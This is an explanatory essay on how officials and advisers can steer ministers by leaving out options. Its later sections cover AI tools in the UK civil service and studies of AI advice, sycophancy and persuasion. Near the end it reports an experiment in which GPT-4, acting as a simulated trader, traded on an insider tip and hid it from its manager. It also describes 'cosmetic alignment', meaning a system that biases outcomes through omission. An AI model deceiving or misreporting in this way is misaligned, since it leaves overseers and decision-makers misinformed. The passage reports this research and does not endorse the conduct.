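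Councillors also differ from ministers, who have more staff and usually more experience. Researchers have tested members of national parliaments, but only in small numbers. Christensen cites one study of 46 Dutch members and another with samples of between 18 and 113 in Canada, Belgium and Israel. Both studies used a scenario in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Like ordinary citizens, politicians were more willing to gamble when the question described deaths rather than lives saved. The Dutch study suggested that the wording affected them less when they were familiar with the kind of decision.

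Most of the framing experiments also gave each politician only one version of the facts. James Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, found that the effect of wording on students often disappeared when they also encountered the opposite wording. A minister whose special adviser points out that 60% satisfied means 40% dissatisfied may be much harder to influence than the councillors were.

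The three conditions in the 2021 study can't be combined into an estimate of how often officials steer. Even if 40% of officials were willing and every politician was susceptible, officials would gain nothing from steering unless they disagreed with the politician about the decision. In the framing experiments, researchers wrote the slanted papers, and Christensen says research is still needed on whether anyone uses such methods on politicians in practice.

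Research on the people who write advice mostly tests how they judge evidence themselves. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes experiments with 1,713 American local policymakers, including government employees, on how they weigh evidence when recommending that a policy be expanded. Researchers could test steering more directly by giving officials a file that includes a trial undermining the policy they prefer, asking them to write the submission to the minister, and counting how many leave the trial out.

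## What happened when ministers got their own advisers

A minister who suspects that officials have left a trial out of a submission can ask an adviser to look for it. Since the 1960s governments have given ministers their own advisers, in arrangements ranging from one aide in the private office to thousands of political appointees. No government introduced advisers as an experiment, and comparing decisions before and after they arrived seldom shows what difference they made. Ministers who already distrusted their officials were often the keenest to have advisers, and the advisers usually arrived with a new government that changed much else.

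### Special advisers in Britain

Labour had been in opposition for 13 years when Harold Wilson took office in 1964, and some in the party feared that officials had grown used to Conservative policies. Wilson's government brought in a few sympathetic economists, including Thomas Balogh and Nicholas Kaldor. Kaldor advised the chancellor on tax, and his best-known idea was the selective employment tax of 1966, which charged service firms for each worker. The Treasury might never have offered ministers this option itself. The tax was unpopular and lasted only until 1973.

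In 1974 Wilson let cabinet ministers appoint up to two advisers each. He later said one of their jobs was to act as a "sieve" for papers on their way to the minister. By the end of March 2026 there were 159 special advisers, who had cost £17.9 million that year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026). The number of advisers was the highest on record and 22% higher than a year earlier, as Dunton (2026) reported in *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer*. They still make up only 0.03% of the civil service. The environment secretary had five, one of whom worked half the time for the energy secretary.

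Departments don't normally advertise special adviser jobs, according to the Institute for Government. The law bars special advisers from authorising spending or managing permanent officials. Their appointments end when their minister leaves the post, or after a general election at the latest, so an adviser who has just learned river policy may lose the job in a reshuffle.

For *Special Advisers* (2014), the fullest British study, Ben Yong and Robert Hazell compiled a record of people who had held the job since 1979 and interviewed advisers, ministers and officials. They found that advisers did much more policy work than their reputation as spin doctors suggested, and that their work depended heavily on the minister. Many were young, knew politics better than they knew government, and got little training. Officials often welcomed a good adviser, who could tell them what the minister wanted.

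In the rivers case, an adviser can tell the policy team in the first week that the minister is open to a ban on fertiliser. This can stop the team from leaving the ban out because it wrongly guesses that the minister would reject it. An adviser who is also dealing with floods, food prices and the minister's speech will find it much harder to discover a trial that the team has not mentioned. The team may also become more guarded, as Tony Benn's officials did when they learned that his advisers were reading their briefs.

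Research from other countries also relies mostly on what the people involved say. Bach reports that ministers in New Zealand told researchers they hired advisers to challenge officials' proposals and bring in outside views. In Australia, a study by Maria Maley found that advisers constantly produced ideas, and that officials thought the advisers were unrealistic about how much policy could change and how fast. Bach noted that there was little research on whether advisers' ideas differ from officials', and that nobody had tested the common assumption that advisers are more partisan in their advice. If the two groups give similar advice, a minister who hears from both may have less choice than she thinks.

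### When the adviser becomes the filter

Suppose an adviser has assured a farmers' group that there will be no ban. If officials write a submission recommending one, the adviser can keep sending it back for more work until the minister has to announce something else. She will think her officials never suggested a ban. The adviser has steered her with the same methods officials use, and she is less likely to suspect it because she chose the adviser herself.

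Öhberg, Munk Christiansen and Niklasson looked for this kind of filtering in Denmark and Sweden. As Bach reports, advisers controlled officials' access to ministers, which made officials compete harder to get their views across. The researchers found no evidence that advisers restricted the options officials could consider. This is somewhat reassuring, though an option that officials are free to consider can still fail to reach the minister. Maley found that advisers can also help officials by drawing a minister's attention to a proposal she would otherwise have missed. Bach warns that officials are likely to see an adviser's intervention as obstruction while advisers see it as quality control, so surveying only one group could give a misleading answer.

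Prime ministers have also used advisers to keep control of other ministers. Under the official rules, special advisers serve the prime minister and the government as a whole, not just the minister who appointed them. In February 2020 Boris Johnson told his chancellor, Sajid Javid, to dismiss his advisers and accept a team shared with Downing Street. Javid resigned instead. A chancellor with shared advisers has less protection if Downing Street slants the advice. By late that year the government had 114 special advisers, according to the statistics page *Special Advisers*, of whom 51 worked for Johnson and seven jointly for him and the new chancellor. In March 2026 the prime minister had 54 advisers, about a third of the total.

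### Two units at the centre

Edward Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971 because cabinet ministers came to meetings with briefs from their own departments. These covered how a proposal would affect the department but included very little on whether it was a good idea. Victor Rothschild, a scientist who had run research at Shell, led the new unit of fewer than 20 officials and outsiders. It worked for the whole cabinet, and when a department brought a proposal, the unit could send every minister a short brief with questions the department would have preferred not to answer.

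The unit raised some important questions early, warning before the crisis of 1973 that oil was likely to become much more expensive. But it had no minister to fight for its conclusions. In 1977 it proposed drastic changes to Britain's diplomatic service, and the Foreign Office and its allies defeated most of them. In 1982 somebody leaked its paper on ways to cut public spending, which included replacing the National Health Service with private insurance. The leak embarrassed Margaret Thatcher, who abolished the unit after the 1983 election. Ministers had created it partly to get options that departments would not offer, but merely receiving such an option could harm them politically.

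The Policy Unit that Wilson set up in 1974 under Bernard Donoughue served only the prime minister. Donoughue encouraged James Callaghan to give his 1976 speech at Ruskin College on school standards, a subject the education department had largely left to teachers and local councils. The unit helped Callaghan start a debate that the department hadn't asked for. Later prime ministers kept a policy unit in some form, probably because it answered to them.

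Survival is a poor measure of whether either unit improved decisions. A prime minister will keep staff who help him get his way even if the policies fail, and may close a unit because its warnings were sound and unwelcome. Tessa Blackstone and William Plowden's *Inside the Think Tank* (1988) describes the Central Policy Review Staff in detail, but both had worked there. Nobody can say what the cabinets it advised would have decided without the staff's briefs.

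### Ministers' cabinets in France and Belgium

French and Belgian ministers have long had much larger personal staffs, called cabinets. A member of a minister's cabinet follows one part of the department's work, negotiates with other ministers' cabinets and often writes the instructions that officials receive. A Belgian minister with a large cabinet can get a policy drafted without relying on the department.

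Giving a minister a cabinet, a personal staff of advisers, largely removes officials' control over the options, but the minister may hear very little from the people who run the schemes. Around 2000 the Belgian federal government tried to abolish cabinets and return policy work to the departments, in a programme called the Copernicus reform. Ministers kept appointing trusted people to the smaller units that replaced the cabinets, and much of the old system survived. In 2017 Emmanuel Macron's government in France limited a full minister's cabinet to ten members so that ministers would work more directly with the heads of their departments. It raised the limit to 15 in 2020.

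In France, most members of a minister's cabinet, or personal staff, are career officials on loan. They know the files and can recognise a weak argument from their former colleagues, which few British special advisers can do. But they also expect to go back, so they may hesitate to embarrass a director who could be their next boss. French ministers therefore get more expertise from their cabinets than British ministers get from special advisers, but perhaps less independence.

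Both governments evidently came to think that cabinets had cut ministers off from their departments. Their reforms don't show how often this happened. Differences between French and British policy aren't good evidence of the effect of cabinets either, because the two countries train, promote and organise their officials so differently.

### Appointees in charge of American programmes

An American president appoints about 4,000 people, many of whom run agencies rather than advise the people who do. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, the political scientist David Lewis (2007) asked whether these appointees ran their agencies well. He used ratings from the budget office in George W. Bush's White House, which scored federal programmes from 0 to 100 on purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half the score.

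Lewis compared more than 600 programmes. After he allowed for other differences between the programmes, those under a politically appointed bureau chief scored roughly five points lower than those under a career official. The appointees tended to have more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was related to the scores. Career officials had worked longer in the bureau and stayed longer in the job, and both were linked to better scores.

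This comparison is more informative than most of the evidence on advisers. Both groups of managers served the same president and answered the same questions, and Bush's budget office had no obvious reason to mark down Bush's appointees. But presidents don't assign appointees at random. If they send appointees to bureaus that they distrust or that are already in trouble, the appointees will look worse than they are. Lewis could adjust for differences he could measure, such as the type of programme, but not for everything a president knew when choosing whom to send. His results make it likely that inexperience harms performance, but they don't prove that replacing an appointee with a career official would raise a given programme's score by five points.

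The scores also don't measure steering. A president might accept a slightly worse-run programme in return for a manager who tells him what it is doing. But an appointee who is new to the bureau and leaves within a few years is badly placed to notice what career staff haven't told him.

### Making career officials easier to dismiss

Donald Trump's administration has tried to control career officials without replacing them, by taking away their job protection. Trump first created a category for such officials, Schedule F, in October 2020, and Joe Biden abolished it soon after taking office, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*. Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career, which covers career staff whose work influences policy. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment,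 issued the final rule in February 2026 and estimated that it would affect about 50,000 people.

On 3 June 2026 Trump moved the first, much smaller group into the new category. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, puts the number at about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, 97% of them at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. The White House budget office, which has a workforce of 518, put in 137 positions, while the much larger Department of Agriculture put in 81. Many of the jobs involve managing staff, purchasing or budgets, but the list also includes epidemiologists and other scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The change took effect the same day, according to a memo to agencies (Kupor 2026, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*).

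The administration argues that an elected president can't govern through officials whom nobody can remove. According to the rule, supervisors "report great difficulty removing employees for poor performance or misconduct" (quoted in Luhby, 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*). The rule is also aimed at officials who deliberately subvert the president's orders. Scott Kupor, the personnel office's director, wrote that most civil servants carry out the law faithfully but that some "resist or slow-walk" the president's policies, according to FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*. The office also says that the rule forbids political discrimination and mass layoffs.

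Opponents don't trust those assurances. Max Stier, head of the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, told FedScoop that the administration could replace experts with supporters who would do the president's bidding. The officials affected can no longer appeal against dismissal. Their whistleblower complaints now go to their own agency's general counsel instead of an independent office, according to Defense One (2026).

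Opponents also say the change is illegal. In a lawsuit against the administration, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress allowed presidents to exempt only political appointees from these protections. Bednar adds that removing the protections from current employees without a hearing may violate the Constitution, though he expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to this argument than lower courts. The lawsuit was still open in the summer of 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*.

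Judges have since ruled against the administration in related disputes. In September one blocked it from asking applicants for career jobs how they would advance Trump's policies (Raymond, *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*). In October another found that it had unlawfully fired a career prosecutor (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). Neither ruling decided whether the new schedule is lawful.

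It is too early to measure how the schedule has affected advice. The threat of dismissal might well reduce the slow-walking that Kupor complains of. It should work less well against steering, because a superior notices open disagreement more easily than an omission. Officials who want to keep their jobs may therefore learn to give unwelcome advice less often and to hide their omissions more carefully.

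### George's multiple advocacy

All these arrangements strengthen one side against another. Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, wanted American presidents to organise the disagreement instead. He had found that advice to presidents could go wrong when advisers settled their differences before the president heard of them, when nobody was willing to argue for an unpopular option, or when the president depended on a single source of information.

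George thought a president needed several advisers with different views and roughly equal influence, expertise, information, analytical staff and skill in argument. The president also had to allow time for a proper debate. Somebody neutral had to manage the process, strengthen weak advocates and find new ones for options that nobody had defended.

George Ball's experience shows why advisers need resources. In 1964 and 1965 Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against sending more American forces to Vietnam. President Johnson heard him, but Ball worked with very little help, while his opponents had the Pentagon's staff and intelligence. Colleagues came to treat him as a devil's advocate. Listening to Ball may even have made Johnson more confident, because Johnson could feel that he had considered the alternative.

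For the rivers decision, the minister could ask one team to argue for payments and another to argue for a ban. Both would get the department's files, an economist and equal time with her. In the formal models, opposed advisers protect a minister only if both sides know the facts. Equal resources would help the team arguing for a ban to find a disappointing trial.

The manager must not favour either policy, because whoever decides which arguments are ready for the minister can easily become the new person controlling what she hears, as Kissinger did for Nixon. In Britain the private office or the cabinet secretary might do this job. Neither would find it easy to give a rival team the same access as the department, which employs most of the experts and holds the data. A busy minister would have time to do this for only a few decisions a year.

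The best-documented trial of multiple advocacy in government is President Ford's Economic Policy Board, which coordinated economic advice from 1974 to 1977. Roger Porter, in *Presidential Decision Making* (1980), described the board as multiple advocacy in practice and thought it had served Ford well. But Porter had helped run the board, and Ford was unusually willing to listen to his advisers argue. Another president might have ignored the same system, so the case shows that multiple advocacy is workable but gives much less evidence on whether it leads to better decisions.

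Laboratory experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but in a much simpler setting. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students work on the same problem. Some groups looked for consensus, some had a devil's advocate, and others debated two opposed plans. Both forms of organised conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, but students in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to go on working together. That willingness would matter more in a ministry, where a special adviser who has exposed a gap in the department's paper still needs the same officials' help the next day.

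## Studies of AI systems as advisers

Unlike a special adviser, software has no working relationship with officials to protect, so a minister could in principle use it to check every paper in the red box. The British government has instead given its AI tools mainly to the officials who write the papers. In January 2025 it launched Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants named after the permanent secretary in *Yes Minister*. The tools rely on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next.

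### What the Humphrey tools do

Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* lists five tools in the original set. Each does a job that can affect what a minister learns:

- Consult sorts replies to public consultations into themes. This work can take months, and contractors charge around £100,000 a time for it, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive*. A minister who reads only the themes may miss a point that few people made.
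- Parlex searches decades of parliamentary debate. The Decoder's *UK government building AI suite nicknamed Humphrey to modernize public services* describes its "parliamentary vibe check", which looks for likely objections from the government's own MPs. Officials who expect a rebellion may drop an option before the minister sees it.
- Minute transcribes and summarises meetings, including some with ministers. A summary can misstate what a minister agreed to, just as an official's minutes can.
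- Redbox summarised the documents that go into ministers' red boxes, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service*, and helped officials prepare briefings.
- Lex finds and summarises the law on a question, and so can influence which options look lawful.

These effects are possibilities. The descriptions of Humphrey concentrate on time saved and don't say whether any minister decided differently because of a tool.

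Much of the original set has since been withdrawn. The government's Incubator for AI retired the Redbox code in December 2025, after giving more than 6,000 people access to the tool. The science and technology department later said in a letter that it had closed its pilots of Redbox and Parlex, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. Consult has lasted longer. The UK government's page on the programme says Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and all central departments should be able to use it from 2027.

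The business and trade department had already developed its own version of Redbox, now called DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a feature that checks submissions before they go to ministers. One policy adviser praised it for challenging the clarity of the argument and the evidence. This could catch a weak case, but a tool that checks only the draft can't identify what the draft leaves out. If the rivers team omits its disappointing trial of payments to farmers, the submission may look clearer and better supported.

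Peter Kyle, technology secretary until September 2025, asked ChatGPT for policy advice. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used a chatbot for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). But ministers who avoid chatbots may still read papers that officials prepared with them. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that 27% of officials in the 2025 Civil Service People Survey, and 50% of those at the Treasury, said AI saved them at least an hour a week. A government spokesperson told Tech.eu that ministers concentrate on directing the work and "making the final decisions".

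### Can software gain real authority?

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. He argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain effective control even if managers still have to approve the result. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that approval can become a formality when people have many decisions to make and little time. They acknowledge that there is not yet enough evidence to say how often people hand their judgement over to AI in this way.

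Park's main concern is the company that makes the model. Before selling the model, the company trains it towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. A customer can change the model's instructions but can't undo the training.

Park tested how much this matters with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either monitoring the contamination while production continues or halting production. In each dilemma, one option fitted the values that companies train models towards, and the other served a legitimate business aim. Park ran every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times with each of three added pressures: shareholder demands, a financial crisis and competition.

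| Model | Dilemmas in which it usually chose the option that fits the training | Share of pressured cases in which its usual choice then changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after it | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The two versions of Llama provide the best evidence because they differ only in their later training. Part of the difference between them comes from how strongly each favoured one option at the start. The version without the later training chose the favoured option only 58% of the time on average in its ten dilemmas, so a small push could change which option it chose most often. The version with the later training chose it 92% of the time in its 19 dilemmas. On the scale Park uses (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), moving from 90% to an even split scores 0.51,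 and moving from 99% scores 1.61.

Park also had both versions of Llama rank five groups by priority in eight company decisions. Before the training, shareholders came first in 69% of the rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%. The training changed which group the model favoured but left the rankings about as unequal as before.

These tests show that a model can have a stubborn leaning that its user didn't choose. They don't show that it controls anyone's decisions, since no people took part and Park supplied both options himself. A stubborn recommendation isn't necessarily bad, since an honest food safety officer might also recommend halting production whatever the shareholders wanted. A model that drew up the list of options and left one out would be a larger risk to a minister.

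De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), of the bank Santander's AI laboratory, focus on that risk in *Towards Selection as Power*. They define selection power as the ability to shape which options exist, which of them reach the decision-maker and how they are framed. They use "cosmetic alignment" to describe a system that passes every check on its records and explanations but still biases the outcome through what it leaves out or emphasises.

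Under the proposed remedy, separate software generates a deliberately long list of options, and the AI system only scores them. Fixed rules and a lottery then decide which options people see, and each one shown must come with arguments for and against it. In simulated tests, again without human deciders, the system could no longer guarantee that its preferred option would be shown, but some options remained much likelier to appear than others. Somebody still has to write the rules that generate the list, and in a government department that would probably be an official.

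### Experiments on people who take AI advice

Other researchers have tested whether AI advice changes what people decide. In an early experiment, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked Americans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among public services. Participants first talked to a model that the researchers had given a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. Their budgets moved towards the model's slant, even among those who supported the other party.

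Later studies tested persuasion on a much larger scale. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Instructions and extra training that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which each of seven models was more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

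In these studies, researchers often told the models to persuade or gave them a slant. An official who steers a minister does so without being asked, so the closer comparison is with a model that slants its advice when its user has only asked for help. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes nearest to measuring this, through its study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users.

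In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how much to invest in shares and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

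The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise arguments that supported the person's leaning than arguments that opposed it. The gap was still 23 points in its replies to standard opening messages, so participants' requests for agreement don't fully explain it. The chatbot's instructions imitated the style of commercial products, so the slant was not wholly spontaneous. However, 54 other models from eight companies showed a similar slant on average.

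After advice from a flattering chatbot, people who had started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, a modest effect. They also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the advice to push people further in the direction they already leaned. The advice seems to have contained enough new information to outweigh the flattery.

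The experiment compared slanted advice with no advice, so it offers a minister only limited reassurance. She already gets advice from her department, and may want to know whether a chatbot would tell her more. The direction of the slant also matters. A sycophantic chatbot favours what its user already wants, so it is more like an official who anticipates the minister's wishes than one who resists them. The chatbot could still do harm if she was leaning towards a mistake and it left out the argument that would have stopped her.

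People don't always choose the adviser who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to find out what 121 people valued, then showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. For example, someone who put family first might be deciding whether to take a promotion. One adviser recommended keeping time free for the children because being present matters. Another made the same recommendation for the sake of a better job later, and the third recommended taking the promotion because the money would help the family.

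When participants chose an adviser to consult, they most often picked the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). They refused all three advisers in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

The study measured whom people would ask for advice, but not whether they would follow it. It also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation that was meant to oppose their values. Even so, the result suggests that an adviser can make an unwelcome policy easier to consider by appealing to the listener's values. Officials who know their minister cares most about clean rivers will probably argue more persuasively against a ban by saying that farmers would evade it than by complaining about its cost to farmers.

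### Officials and AI advisers compared

Officials may want a bigger budget, a particular policy or a quiet life, whereas a language model has no salary or career. Lucau and Voicu argue that a model's bias comes from patterns in its training and isn't strategic. But they think this makes the bias harder to deal with, since a politician can look into a human adviser's record and allegiances but can't inspect how a company trained its model. Nor does a model worry about its reputation. In the cheap-talk models, a minister can allow for an adviser's leaning if she knows what it is. She can't do that with an AI system if nobody has measured its leaning, or if an update has changed it.

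Weber observed that officials' most valuable knowledge comes from the files and from running things, and a general chatbot has neither source. Lucau and Voicu gave six models 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write each bill's official explanatory memorandum. Another AI model then scored the results against the real memoranda, and the three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness. All six did well on routine bills, such as those that put European Union directives into national law, but they gave plausible but baseless reasons for politically unusual bills.

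The scores may be too generous, because an AI judge can share the models' blind spots, but the kind of failure is still informative. A minister who asks a chatbot about paying farmers might get a fluent account of how such schemes usually work and nothing about her department's unpublished trial. The chatbot would have left out the trial because it lacked the information, not to steer her. A tool that could search the department's files might find the trial faster than any special adviser, provided that officials had given it access to the trial's records.

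AI could weaken the advantage that officials gain from late submissions, because a model can draft an alternative in minutes, although someone must still check its cost and legality. According to Head Topics, the business and trade department's study of Redbox found that officials did some tasks faster with it, such as research, but took longer over others, such as analysing data. Faster drafting might also put more papers in the minister's red box, leaving less time for each.

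When several departments use the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose each of ten departments has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a certain kind of evidence. If the departments make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one model with the same weakness, the chance is one in five. On average, two departments overlook the evidence in both cases, but when they share a model, no other department is likely to notice the mistake.

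Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this risk a monoculture of advice. They list several things that might reduce it, including different prompts, personalised systems, cross-checking and people's reluctance to follow a machine. One advantage of a shared tool over ten teams of officials is that a single correction applies everywhere.

A potentially great strength of AI advisers is that their advice can be recorded. A department could keep every question that officials put to a model, every document they gave it and every answer. By contrast, only the people in the room know what Ian Collard told Sir Olly Robbins about Peter Mandelson's vetting. In 2025 *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain Peter Kyle's exchanges with ChatGPT, which would have been impossible if he had asked an official the same questions in a corridor. But even a complete log shows only what the model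 received and produced, not why it left something out, and there won't be a log if an official uses a private account.

Tests are also much easier to run on a model than on officials. A researcher could give a model the rivers file 50 times, with the disappointing trial in it, ask for a submission each time and count how many drafts mention the trial. The researcher could then repeat the test, telling the model first that the minister favours payments and then that she favours a ban. Officials can't be tested this way because they would remember the first attempt and guess the purpose by the second. The results might stop applying, because a company can change a model without notice. A model may also behave differently when the material looks like a test.

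A rival model is much easier to consult than a rival team of officials, which needs staff, data and the minister's time. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, however, a second adviser is sure to help only if the two advisers lean in opposite directions. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the same option in all 20 of Park's dilemmas when the wording was neutral. A manager who had asked both might have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

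Telling models to disagree may not solve the problem. Lucau and Voicu cite research by Bandaru and colleagues in which debating models moved towards left-leaning positions even when the researchers had given them opposing identities. Rival models, like rival human advisers, also need access to the same files, because their debate won't reveal the trial if neither has seen it.

### Does the power belong to whoever sets up the system?

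One view is that comparing AI systems with officials attributes power to the wrong party. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, liken a language model to a calculator because the model performs a function without understanding what it is doing. They want a named person to answer for any work that a model contributes to. Shariff (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, an untested proposal, that AI systems move power to whoever controls their aims and permissions.

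The experiments give this view a good deal of support. Conlon and Schwardmann raised the slant in their chatbot's arguments from 29 to 59 percentage points by adding an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Fisher and colleagues chose the political slant that moved participants' budgets. An official could similarly steer a minister through a drafting tool by telling it to consider only policies that need no new staff. The tool would then leave out the option of hiring more farm inspectors, and the minister might trust its list because a machine had produced it.

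Several parties can hold this power at once. Park distinguishes the company that trains the model, the organisation that writes its standing instructions and the person who asks the question. A freedom of information request showed that Consult, Lex and Parlex all used OpenAI's GPT models, according to *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*. Officials could write the instructions for those tools but could not inspect or reverse OpenAI's training. Fourie and colleagues warn that policymakers may come to depend, sometimes unknowingly, on systems they don't control.

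An omission can change a decision even if nobody intended it to. Llama's makers probably didn't mean to make the model put customers ahead of shareholders in company budgets, yet its rankings changed after they trained it. In the strict sense, steering requires an adviser with a preference, and it is doubtful whether a language model has one. But a consistent leaning can have the same effect on a minister who doesn't know about it. The "departmental view" that the Institute for Government's interviewees described works in much the same way.

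A model may also leave out a fact, apparently on purpose. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a trader in a simulated firm and put it under heavy pressure to make money. The model often traded on an illegal insider tip, then usually left the tip out of its report to its manager, although nobody had told it to hide anything. GPT-4 is an old model, and it was hiding a breach of the rules, not promoting a policy. The omission resembles officials' self-protection, which public inquiries found more often than a wish to steer ministers.

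Perhaps nobody is responsible for an omission in the way the calculator comparison assumes. A drafting tool that worked from past submissions would probably have repeated the health department's unfounded line on infected blood, just as officials did. An inquiry could find that the official who set up the tool had given it every submission on file and asked for an accurate summary. To discover the mistake, he would have had to check the submissions against the medical evidence from the early 1980s.
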